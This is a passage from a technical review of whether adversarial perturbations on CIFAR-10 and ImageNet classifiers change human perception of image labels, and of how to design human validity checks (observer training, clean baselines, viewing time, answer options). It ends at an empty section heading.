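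### Putting the budgets on one scale

Budgets of 30 and 8/255 can't be compared directly because they use different norms and apply to images of different sizes. To compare them, we can divide an ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of values in the image, which gives a typical change per value (the root mean square).

Dividing a perturbation's ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the typical change per value, which we can compare across image sizes. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block. The picture and any perturbation on it look the same, only bigger. Each change now appears 49 times, so the ℓ2 norm is seven times as large. The square root of the number of values is also seven times as large, so the typical change per value stays the same. An ℓ∞ budget needs no division because it limits the largest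 change, which the typical change can't exceed.

| Images and attack | Budget | Values per image | Largest typical change per value | In levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 of 6 | 3,072 | 0.108 | 28 |
| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 3,072 | 0.100 | 25.5 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ImageNet | ℓ2 of 30 | 150,528 | 0.077 | 20 |
| Benchmark, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 8 |
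| Benchmark, ImageNet | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 150,528 | 0.016 | 4 |
| Benchmark, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 of 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

On this scale, the perturbations that changed 90% of answers were about two and a half times the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget and five times the ImageNet budget. So we can't assume that close to 90% of benchmark attacks change the label.

Gaziv and colleagues give a rough idea of where the effect starts. They report that the share of people naming the chosen class passed 10% at a budget of 9, or about 0.023 per value, which is above the ImageNet budget and below the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget. I would not put much weight on this figure, because the same ranking gives other methods scores of 47 and 196, even though the calculation was supposed to stop at 30.

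For several reasons, a benchmark attack is likely to affect people less than the images in the experiment did. An ℓ2 budget lets an attack concentrate its changes where they matter most. With a budget of 30, it could shift about 1,200 pixels by half the scale in all three colours, enough to repaint an animal's face. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four levels. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class than those trained with ℓ2 budgets.

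Other differences suggest the opposite. In a CIFAR-10 picture the whole animal may be a few dozen pixels, which leaves less detail to offset a misleading change. The full ImageNet class list includes many similar breeds of dog, and turning one breed into another probably takes a smaller change than turning a dog into a crab. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which CIFAR-10 perturbations of 32/255, made using a network trained to resist only very small changes, blended one class into another. The altered horse that people no longer recognised came from an attack at 8/255 on a leading robust network, so the CIFAR-10 budget is large enough to change at least some labels.

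### Whether robust networks see as people do

Even if the perturbations that fool robust networks also fool people, it doesn't follow that these networks see in much the same way as people or could replace human labellers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found large disagreements between robust networks and people. They accept that there is some similarity, citing experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which images designed with robust networks changed activity in the visual cortex of non-human primates more strongly than images designed with non-robust networks did.

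Reznik and colleagues took four high-performing robust ImageNet networks and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one network might answer "lion" and the other "race car". An image generator trained on ImageNet produced the candidates, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of noise. The team made 1,008 images using every pair of networks and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

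Each network predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss on the images designed to test it, getting 48.6% to 51.3% right. Each person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always disagree and people must choose one of their answers, so each choice matches exactly one network and the pair's average has to be 50%. But the design doesn't force all four networks to end up near 50%. If one of them had responded to the images as people do, it would have scored higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, the matching network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices.

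The results for networks that weren't used to make the images are easier to interpret. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust networks, all from RobustBench. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, with a range from 60.7% to 73.2%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't match people significantly better, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The experiment included no standard networks, so it doesn't show whether robust networks are closer to people than standard ones are. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one.

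Both findings can be true because the researchers tested different things. Gaziv and colleagues tested whether a change that alters a network's responses also alters people's, which only requires networks and people to respond to some of the same features. Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks and people put the boundary between two classes in the same place.

Suppose an attack gradually gives a dog the features of a cat. A network switches its label to "cat" when the perturbation reaches a norm of 15, and people switch at 30. The network and people appear to agree if they are tested at 30, but they disagree between 15 and 30. Data from Gaziv and colleagues show a gap of this kind. People typically needed about twice as large a perturbation to switch as a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

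Adversarial training also gives little reason to expect agreement far from ordinary photographs. The four networks had learned to keep their answers stable within 4/255 of their training images. The generated images were not held to that limit, and Reznik and colleagues point out that the training does not directly specify where the line between classes should fall beyond it.

For checking an attack, a robust network is therefore a poor substitute for human labellers. If the network classifies a perturbed image of a horse as a dog, people may well still see a horse, as they would between 15 and 30.

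### Which attacks to check

The evidence is good enough to set priorities, though it doesn't give a safe budget for every dataset.

| Attack | Human check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a standard network, ImageNet, at or below an ℓ2 norm of 30 | A small sample | People's answers barely changed, but the evidence comes from one network design and nine broad classes |
| Attack on a robust network, ImageNet at 4/255 | A larger sample | The budget is a fifth as strong as the one that changed 90% of answers, and the full list has many similar classes |
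| Attack on a robust network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Essential | At least some labels change at this budget |
| Any attack at 16/255 or above | Essential | A pattern can change what a picture appears to show even without a robust network |
| Large changes to a few pixels | Essential | Hand edits to about 4.5% of an MNIST digit's pixels left only 3% of answers correct |

Whether a perturbation changes what people see depends on the network the attacker used to find it. Researchers sometimes make perturbations on one network and use them to test another. If they make them on a standard network, people will probably still see the original object, even if the network under test is robust. RobustBench attacks each submitted network directly, so every entry is scored on a different set of perturbed images. A human check of one entry's images therefore can't show whether the labels on another entry's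 images are still correct, especially if one network is standard and the other robust.

Researchers can check a sample of an attack's images to estimate how many no longer match their labels, but this doesn't show which of the unchecked images are affected. The smallest change that makes a label wrong differs from picture to picture, so people have to look at every image to decide which ones to remove from a benchmark.

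## Choosing and training the people who label

People can disagree with a perturbed image's label for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Suppose an attack alters an ImageNet photograph labelled as a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, and an observer calls it a different breed. The attack may have changed how the dog looks, but the study would record the same answer if the observer had never heard of Kelpies, didn't realise that "Kelpie" was one of the 1,000 possible answers, or was looking at a photograph that the dataset had already mislabelled.

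Observers may mislabel a perturbed image because of the perturbation or because they don't know the classes well. To separate these causes, researchers can choose observers who already know the classes or train others to recognize them. They can also measure a clean baseline, which is the share of wrong answers that similar observers give on the unperturbed versions of the same images. Training reduces the errors that come from unfamiliarity, and the baseline measures how much error remains without an attack.

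### How much unfamiliarity matters

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared human accuracy with that of GoogLeNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest. Untrained annotators found the task extremely hard. Their most common mistake was to overlook the right class because they didn't know it was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. Each saw a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class, and chose five classes. The answer was right if any of the five matched the dataset's label.

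| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Error rate | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Share of errors from overlooking the right class | 24% | 48.8% |
| Errors on the 204 images that both labelled | 11 | 24 |

This comparison has only one person at each level of practice. Annotator 2 may have known less about dogs or had less patience, and annotator 1 could get used to the list over many more test images. The two people also labelled different sets of images, but this is less of a worry because the gap is about as wide on the 204 photographs that both labelled (5.4% against 11.8%).

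The causes of the errors are better evidence than the totals. Excluding errors where the annotator overlooked the right class, the error rates would have been about 3.9% and 6.1%, so overlooked classes account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two annotators. Practice should fix this kind of error, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that it became rarer as an annotator got to know the list. Confusing similar breeds or species, which caused 37% of annotator 1's errors, is harder to fix without expertise. A small set of examples can even mislead people. If all 13 pictures of a Kelpie show a black coat, an annotator may wrongly decide that a brown dog isn't one.

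In *Cognitive Relevance Transform for Population Re-Targeting*, people matched ImageNet pictures to the right class only 51.4% of the time and often answered "unknown". They had one guess per picture, so this score isn't comparable with scores that allow five. If an attack study started from a baseline like this, most of the wrong answers could have nothing to do with the attack.

### Five people and 1,000 classes

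Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people much more thoroughly for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Their experiment ran from November 2018 to January 2020 and used only unperturbed photographs, so it is a useful guide to preparing observers but doesn't provide direct evidence about attacks.

The five labellers, A to E, were all members of the research team. A, B and C first made a better answer key for 20,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, and 20,683 from ImageNetV2, a newer collection made by closely following the original procedure. They collected the top answers of 72 networks for each photograph, a total of 182,597 different answers, and judged each one right or wrong, which took three months. A photograph could have several right labels, and 18.2% of the validation photographs did.

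All five labellers began training in October 2019, on validation photographs that would not appear in the test. They practised on groups of similar animals, such as terriers or monkeys, with immediate feedback on every answer, and then discussed the distinctions. The team wrote a 400-page labelling guide and asked a dog-competition judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds. To avoid overlooking a class, labellers could search for it by name or browse a diagram of all 1,000 classes. They also had 100 example photographs per class, instead of the 13 in the earlier test.

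A, B and C had already seen the test photographs and their labels, so they stayed away from the data for six months before training in case they had memorised any answers. D and E had never seen the photographs. For the test, the team shuffled together 1,000 photographs from each collection, and all five labelled all 2,000 over 28 days. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph and 36 hours on the whole task. Any valid label counted as right.

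| Accuracy | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNetV2 | 590 object classes, ImageNet | 590 object classes, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

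On object classes, the best labeller beat the best network by 4.1 points on ImageNet and 10.7 points on ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues correctly round the ImageNetV2 gap to 11% in their paper, but the conference's abstract page gives it as 10%.

Most of the labellers' errors involved animals. The lowest score on object classes was 96.7%. All five people misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. If an attacker had perturbed those ten, all five trained labellers would have rejected the original label, and their errors would have been wrongly attributed to the attack. Response times can help identify such cases. On photographs where the median labeller took a minute or less, every labeller was at least 97.5% correct.

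The labellers had trained only on the original collection, but their scores on the two collections differed by less than a point. The networks' scores fell by five to eight points. This suggests that the labellers had learned the classes rather than the quirks of one set of photographs, as an attack study requires.

The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training raised these scores. The labellers also helped decide which answers were right. After the test, they reviewed the human answers that no network had given, and about a third of the 2,000 photographs had labels added or changed. They weren't allowed to look up their own answers, and the review also included networks' answers. But a labeller who mistakes one terrier for another in the test may make the same mistake in the review.

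### Who should do the labelling

Few attack studies can train people this much. An easier option is to use classes that people already know, as Gaziv and colleagues did with their nine kinds of animal. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* took the same approach with 16 everyday classes, including chair, clock and bear, and tested 145 people on distorted ImageNet photographs. But broad classes hide small changes. If an attack turns a Kelpie into another breed, the ImageNet label is wrong, but people whose only suitable answer is "dog" will not report a change. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because the benchmark itself has only ten classes, and most people know them all.

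If fine distinctions matter, people can learn a few classes at a time. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set with seven trained annotators, none of them subject specialists. Each worked on groups of related classes and studied the pictures in a group before labelling any of them. An attack study could similarly give one observer the terriers and another the snakes. But an attack can make a picture look like something outside its group, so the observers would also need a way to answer "none of these". Volkov and colleagues had to keep revising their class definitions as odd cases turned up. In an attack study, it would be safer to settle the definitions on clean images, before anyone sees the results for the attacked ones.

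Experts need less training. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels on fine distinctions. But even an expert can't use information that isn't in the picture. Shankar and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell similar breeds apart in a photograph of a mixed-breed dog. Volkov and colleagues corrected one snake's label with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Observers in an attack study should not be able to search this way, because a search on the perturbed picture might find the clean one.

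The remaining option is to recruit many crowd workers and screen them. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) gave workers 60 CIFAR-10 practice images in three blocks and made them repeat any block on which they scored below 75%. They also removed 14 people who failed attention checks. This works well for ten familiar classes, but screening doesn't teach workers to distinguish 118 breeds of dog. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) avoided this problem by asking workers about only two classes at a time and showing them clear examples of both.

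For ImageNet, I would use broad classes to test whether an attack changes what people see, and trained people or experts to estimate how many of the benchmark's own labels no longer fit the images after the attack. For CIFAR-10, screened crowd workers are probably good enough.

### What people score on clean CIFAR-10 images

Several studies have measured how often people agree with CIFAR-10's labels on unaltered images. The largest, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), produced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test images. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students each labeled 1,000 test images with no time limit. The blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) reports one person's score.

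| Source | Observers | Answers per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* | 1 person | 1, for 400 images | About 94% |
| Ho-Phuoc | 60 students | 6 | 93.91% |
| Battleday and colleagues, using CIFAR-10H | 2,570 crowd workers | About 51 | 95% |

These scores are close even though the observers prepared differently. The students could look through as many of the 50,000 training images as they liked, while the crowd workers had to pass a practice round of 60 images. This suggests that extra practice adds little when there are only ten familiar classes. Ho-Phuoc thinks more practice might still help with the hard images, because the students saw mostly easy ones and probably stopped practising too early.

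Accuracy averaged 94% or 95% but varied widely between people and between images. Individual crowd workers scored from 71% to 100%. In Ho-Phuoc's study, all six students were right about 7,929 of the images and all six were wrong about 29. Exactly one student was wrong about 1,247 images, and these errors made up about a third of all wrong answers. Four or more students were wrong about 214 images, or 2.1%.

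The baseline therefore depends on how the researchers count answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that about 5% of individual answers in CIFAR-10H disagree with the dataset's label, but the most common answer disagrees for only 0.8% of images. Even without any attack, researchers should expect an error rate of about 5% or 6% if they show each image to one person, and less than 1% if they take the most common of 50 answers.

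Battleday and colleagues found that people most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. So if one person calls an attacked horse a deer, that is weak evidence that the attack caused the mistake. The attack is a much more likely cause if the same person calls the horse a ship.

### When the label was wrong before the attack

Some of these disagreements come from wrong labels in the dataset. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this test, at least 0.15% of MNIST's test labels are wrong, 0.54% of CIFAR-10's and 5.83% of ImageNet's. The true figures may be higher because the workers checked only flagged images. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images whose labels failed the test, 32 had no majority for any answer.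 Many of the labels counted as wrong may therefore belong to images that people can't identify reliably.

Volkov and colleagues checked every validation image and put ImageNet's figure at about 12%. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Such figures depend on the relabelling. When Guo compared this one with an earlier relabelling of the same images, the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of them. Still, the problem is large enough to affect conclusions about networks. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) re-examined the remaining ImageNet errors of top networks and found that nearly half were not mistakes.

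A wrong label can make an attack look more harmful than it was, as with the brown blur labelled "horse" that people call a deer both before and after the attack. It can also hide a real change. If the dataset labels a deer "horse" and an attack makes it look like a horse, people's answers will match the label and the study will record no change.

Images with several objects cause a different problem. Shankar and colleagues show a wedding photograph whose ImageNet label is "picket fence", although the fence is in the background and the gown is much more prominent. An observer who answers "gown" for the attacked version is right, and the fence may be untouched. Accepting any label that fits the clean photograph would count this answer as correct, but it would also miss an attack that erased the fence and left the gown. It is better to ask observers separately whether the originally labelled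 object is still there.

Wrong labels are also more common among the images that networks get wrong, which are the ones researchers usually want people to check. Guo found that 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among the images that all 66 networks in one test misclassified. On CIFAR-10, one strict selection left 13 images, and 7 of them had wrong labels. None of these images had been attacked. Guo gives a simple formula for the effect:

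$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the selected images, π the share in the whole test set, f the fraction of all images selected, and c the fraction of wrongly labelled images that the selection includes. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table fails on 26.3% of images under attack. If those failures include every wrongly labelled image, c is 1 and θ is 0.8% divided by 0.263, or about 3%. This maximum is nearly four times the share in the whole test set. For an ImageNet network that fails on 40% of attacked images, the maximum would be about 28%. A published average can't correct for this increase, so researchers need a clean baseline for the particular images they show people.

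### What training can spoil

Training can also make people worse judges of an attack. If observers practise on attacked images and get feedback based on the original labels, they may learn that a certain smear of colour usually means "horse" and give that answer without seeing a horse. The study would then overstate how many attacked images still look like their original class. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* used a safer design for filtered images. People studied ten unfiltered examples of each of ten classes before seeing a mix of filtered and unfiltered pictures.

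Even clean practice images can give away answers if their attacked versions appear in the test. Someone who has just seen a clear picture of a horse may label the attacked version correctly from memory, even if the attack has made the horse unrecognisable. Sharif and colleagues avoided this by showing the clean and attacked versions to separate groups.

Observers who know the hypothesis are another risk. The five labellers in the ImageNet study and the untrained observers in the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues were all members of the research teams. A researcher who expects an attack to destroy labels may be quick to call a blurry horse unrecognisable, while one who hopes the benchmark is sound may still label it a horse. Mixing clean and attacked images helps only if observers can't tell them apart, and they often can when the perturbation budget is large. Outside observers who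 don't know the purpose of the study are a better safeguard.

Suggestions from networks can also influence people. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators saw 20 network predictions for each image. These helped them remember the classes but, as the paper acknowledges, may have biased them. The bias would be much worse with attacked images, because the attack may have fooled the networks that make the suggestions.

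Finally, training can make people unlike the ordinary viewers they are supposed to represent. After studying a 400-page guide, someone may identify a breed from the shape of one ear when most people would see only a brown patch. Ho-Phuoc suggests that people may recognise some hard CIFAR-10 images by their similarity to training images rather than by understanding the scene. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object they could find, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team asked only for objects that stand out at first sight.

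None of these studies measured the size of these effects in a test of attacks. A reasonable compromise is to train one group on clean images until they know the classes, and to have a second group with less training label the same attacked images. If the two groups disagree much more about the attacked images than about the clean ones, the result depends on whose perception the study is supposed to measure.

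### Subtracting the clean-image error

Suppose an attack destroys the label of 20% of the images in every class. Untrained observers correctly name 60% of the clean images, and trained observers 95%. For simplicity, assume that nobody guesses a destroyed label by luck, and that nobody who mislabels a clean image gives the original label for its attacked version. Untrained observers then give the original label for 48% of the attacked images (80% of 60%), and trained observers for 76% (80% of 95%).

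| | Untrained observers | Trained observers |
|---|---|---|
| Error on attacked images | 52% | 24% |
| Error on clean images | 40% | 5% |
| Difference | 12 points | 19 points |
| Difference divided by clean accuracy | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% | 19 ÷ 95 = 20% |

The error on attacked images overstates the attack's effect, especially with untrained observers. Subtracting the clean-image error understates it, because an attack can't cause an error on an image that people already mislabeled. Dividing that difference by the clean accuracy gives the true 20% for both groups. But this works only if the attack affects familiar and unfamiliar classes equally, which is doubtful if the unfamiliar ones are mostly similar breeds of dog. This assumption matters much less with trained observers.

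In Ho-Phuoc's study, 60 students had an error rate of 6.09% on clean images. A new person labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random noise added and got 9.90% wrong. Part or all of the 3.8-point difference could come from the person rather than the noise, because nobody measured that person's accuracy on clean images.

When people have labelled both the clean and attacked versions of every image, researchers can also see which labels changed. For example, researchers could have separate groups label the two versions of 200 CIFAR-10 images and take the most common answer as each version's label.

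| | Attacked version: original label | Attacked version: another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version: original label | 158 | 30 |
| Clean version: another answer | 2 | 10 |

People mislabelled 40 of the 200 attacked images (20%) and 12 of the 200 clean ones (6%), a difference of 28 images, or 14 percentage points. The table shows that 30 images lost their original label under attack, which is 16% of the 188 that people labelled correctly when clean. Another two were mislabelled only when clean, so the net difference is 28. The other ten mislabelled attacked images were also mislabelled when clean, and would have counted against the attack if nobody had labelled the clean versions.

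## Choosing the viewing time and the answers on offer

Labelling the clean and attacked versions of an image shows whether people's answers changed, but those answers also depend on how long people can look and which answers they can choose. In one part of an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, a person might see an airplane for less than a tenth of a second and then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The researchers deliberately offered no correct answer. With ten seconds and a "neither" option, hardly anyone would mistake the airplane for a cat or a dog. Two studies of the same attack can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same image because they use different viewing times or answer options.

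### A glimpse or a long look

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks can also mislead people. Each of their 38 participants completed between 140 and 950 trials. In each trial, a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, stop people from processing the picture after it disappears. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. The researchers kept the display short so that people would make some mistakes even on clean pictures, which makes a small additional effect from the perturbation easier to measure.

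The pictures came from ImageNet and showed six familiar classes in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. Each session used one pair. The team computed every perturbation on ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbations were large enough for people to see. Their ℓ∞ norm was 32 levels out of 255 (four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10), except for the pictures in the last row of the table below, where it was 40.

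| Picture | Was the right answer on offer? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | Yes | How many mistakes the short display causes |
| Photograph perturbed towards the other class in the pair | Yes | Whether the perturbation adds mistakes |
| Photograph with its perturbation turned upside down | Yes | Whether any similar clutter would add as many |
| Photograph of something else, perturbed towards one class in the pair | No | Whether the perturbation steers the choice |

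The upside-down perturbation has the same size and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the picture. Two networks not used to make the perturbations were fooled by 57% to 89% of the attacked pictures, while the upside-down perturbation changed their answers on at most 1.5% of pictures.

The effect on people was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analysed the same data and estimated that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the attacked pictures than on the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). The effect also varied between people. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls.

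The last row of the table is the better evidence that the perturbations did more than add clutter. If they had only made the pictures harder to see, people forced to call an airplane a cat or a dog would have picked the attacker's choice half the time. For all three pairs, they picked it significantly more often. The bias was significant in people's quick answers but not in their slowest ones.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class of the images, because the perturbations generally did not change the answer of someone with unlimited time. Their evidence for this was thin. They invited readers to look at the example images, and they emailed 13 participants about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake.

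Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version of the cat and dog test with 50 people recruited online. They mislabeled 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of pictures with the upside-down perturbation. People with time were therefore right about most attacked pictures, as Elsayed and colleagues had said. But the 4.6-point difference between the two error rates is within the range of differences found with the brief display. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different people and the untimed one covered only one pair. Still, there is no sign that extra time removed the effect of the perturbation.

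Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such large perturbations may have covered details that distinguish a cat from a dog. If so, people could not recover those details by looking longer. The average error of 13.5% also does not show how the errors were spread across the pictures. If each picture misled a few people, the original labels are probably all still correct, but if a few pictures misled nearly everyone, the labels of those pictures are no longer correct.

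A validity check should let people look for as long as they like. The benchmark's assumption is that the label still fits the picture, and a first impression is poor evidence of whether it does. A brief display also causes mistakes unrelated to the attack. Viewing time may matter less for perturbations from robust networks, since Gaziv and colleagues found similar effects at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

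Some studies compromise by allowing a few seconds. *LAION-C* (2025) gave 19 students 2.5 seconds to view each distorted picture and another two seconds to choose among 16 classes. That is plenty of time for a clear photograph of a bear, but perhaps not for a blurry 32 × 32 picture that could be a horse or a deer. The test interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has no time limit but records how long each answer takes, so researchers can still find the pictures that made people hesitate. It also enlarges CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 by turning each pixel into a solid block, because ordinary enlargement smooths the picture, which could blur out part of the perturbation and make the attack look more harmless than it is.

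### Influence without a changed label

Some questions are unsuitable even when people have unlimited time to answer. In three further experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The perturbations were much smaller this time, with ℓ∞ norms of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels.

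| The two versions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| One perturbed to look more like its own class, the other less like it | The perturbation may only sharpen or blur the object |
| One perturbed towards a wrong class, the other with a mirror image of that perturbation | People may choose whichever looks more distorted |
| Each perturbed towards a different wrong class | The question makes little sense |

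In the last of these, people might see two nearly identical pictures of an omelette. In some blocks of trials they were asked to choose the more cat-like picture, and in others the one more like a second class. Sharpness or distortion can't explain the results, because people answered differently about the same pair when the question changed.

In all three experiments, people tended to pick the version that the networks predicted. The average bias was small, between 3 and 7 points above the 50% expected from guessing. In the omelette experiment, people picked the predicted version on 52% of trials with the smallest perturbation. A network not used to make the perturbations favoured that version 85.3% of the time. The team could detect a 2-point effect because 389 people each completed 96 of these trials, giving more than 37,000 answers across the four perturbation sizes.

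This result shows that tiny perturbations influence perception, but not that any label changed, because people have to choose in a comparison even when neither picture looks like the named class. Suppose we rated each picture's resemblance to each class from 0 to 100, and one version scored 95 for omelette and 1 for cat, while the other scored 95 and 2. A perfectly sensitive viewer would always choose the second as more cat-like, but would call both omelettes. So even 100% agreement on the comparison wouldn't show that either label had changed.

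The actual figure was 52%, which is what would result if people sensed the difference on about one trial in 25 and guessed on the rest (4% plus half of the remaining 96%). *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original class clearly. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single attacked pictures, and people made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

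A small influence could still matter for a picture that was already ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph that looked rather like a dog before it was changed. A perturbation of only eight levels, the same as the CIFAR-10 budget, made it more dog-like even when people looked for a long time. They chose the photograph as an illustration and left it out of their experiment, so it isn't evidence of how common such pictures are. To find them in a benchmark, researchers have to ask people what each picture shows, because the comparison question would also detect a bias in pictures that clearly show an omelette.

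### Picking the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures, and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess those answers. They ran eight experiments on five sets of images, with 200 people in each of the first seven and 400 in the last.

Two of the sets consisted of "fooling images", patterns that show no real object but a network confidently labels as one. For example, the network might label a round golden blob a "bagel". The other sets began with something recognisable: handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a small altered patch near the corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface texture.

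Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table gives both figures.

| Pictures | What people chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
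|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | The network's label and a random one from the set | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | The network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 patterns like television static | The 8 pictures, to match a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
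| 100 altered digits | The nine digits other than the original | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with an altered patch | The network's label and a random one from the set | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 altered objects | The network's label and a random one from the set | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will agree with the network on about one picture. A person who agreed on two therefore counted as above chance, despite disagreeing on 46. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test by luck. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half the pictures or more. Zhou and Firestone's measure is good evidence that people do better than chance, but it shows little about how often they agree with the network.

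Neither column measures validity. Five of the eight experiments used patterns that had no original label to preserve. In the other three, the picture showed a recognisable object, but people couldn't choose it as their answer. Someone who sees a clear daisy with a speckled corner can't answer "daisy", and may pick "jaguar" over "milk can" because the speckles look a little like fur. That answer counts as agreement with the network even though the person still sees a daisy.

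People's answers about the altered digits depend on the question. The researchers who altered the digits had found that people kept giving the original digit when asked what they saw. Zhou and Firestone used the same kind of digits but asked which other digit the machine had seen, and 89% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. The first result suggests that the labels survived. The second is compatible with it because Zhou and Firestone's question ruled out the original digit as an answer.

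This experiment is weak even as a test of whether people can guess the network's answer. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that analyzes the raw data, found that people answered "8" far more than any other digit, regardless of the network's answer. That shows little insight into a particular network, though it may be a sensible guess, since stray marks can close the loops of many digits. Only 15.1% of people did significantly better than chance.

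With the 48 patterns, the results were almost the same whether people guessed the machine's answer or said what they saw. The blog post points out that people may have been choosing the label that seemed to fit in both cases. That is plausible for a golden blob labeled "bagel", because the blob isn't recognizably anything else. The result doesn't show that the wording of the question would matter as little for a photograph of a horse.

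Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither a classifier nor the people in these experiments could express the difference, because they had to choose a label. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people recognised most of the pictures, in the sense of quickly seeing an object without being given any labels. For an attack to invalidate a picture of a horse, the animal must no longer look to be a horse, and a patch of coat that looks like a dog isn't enough.

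### Why the wrong answers on offer matter

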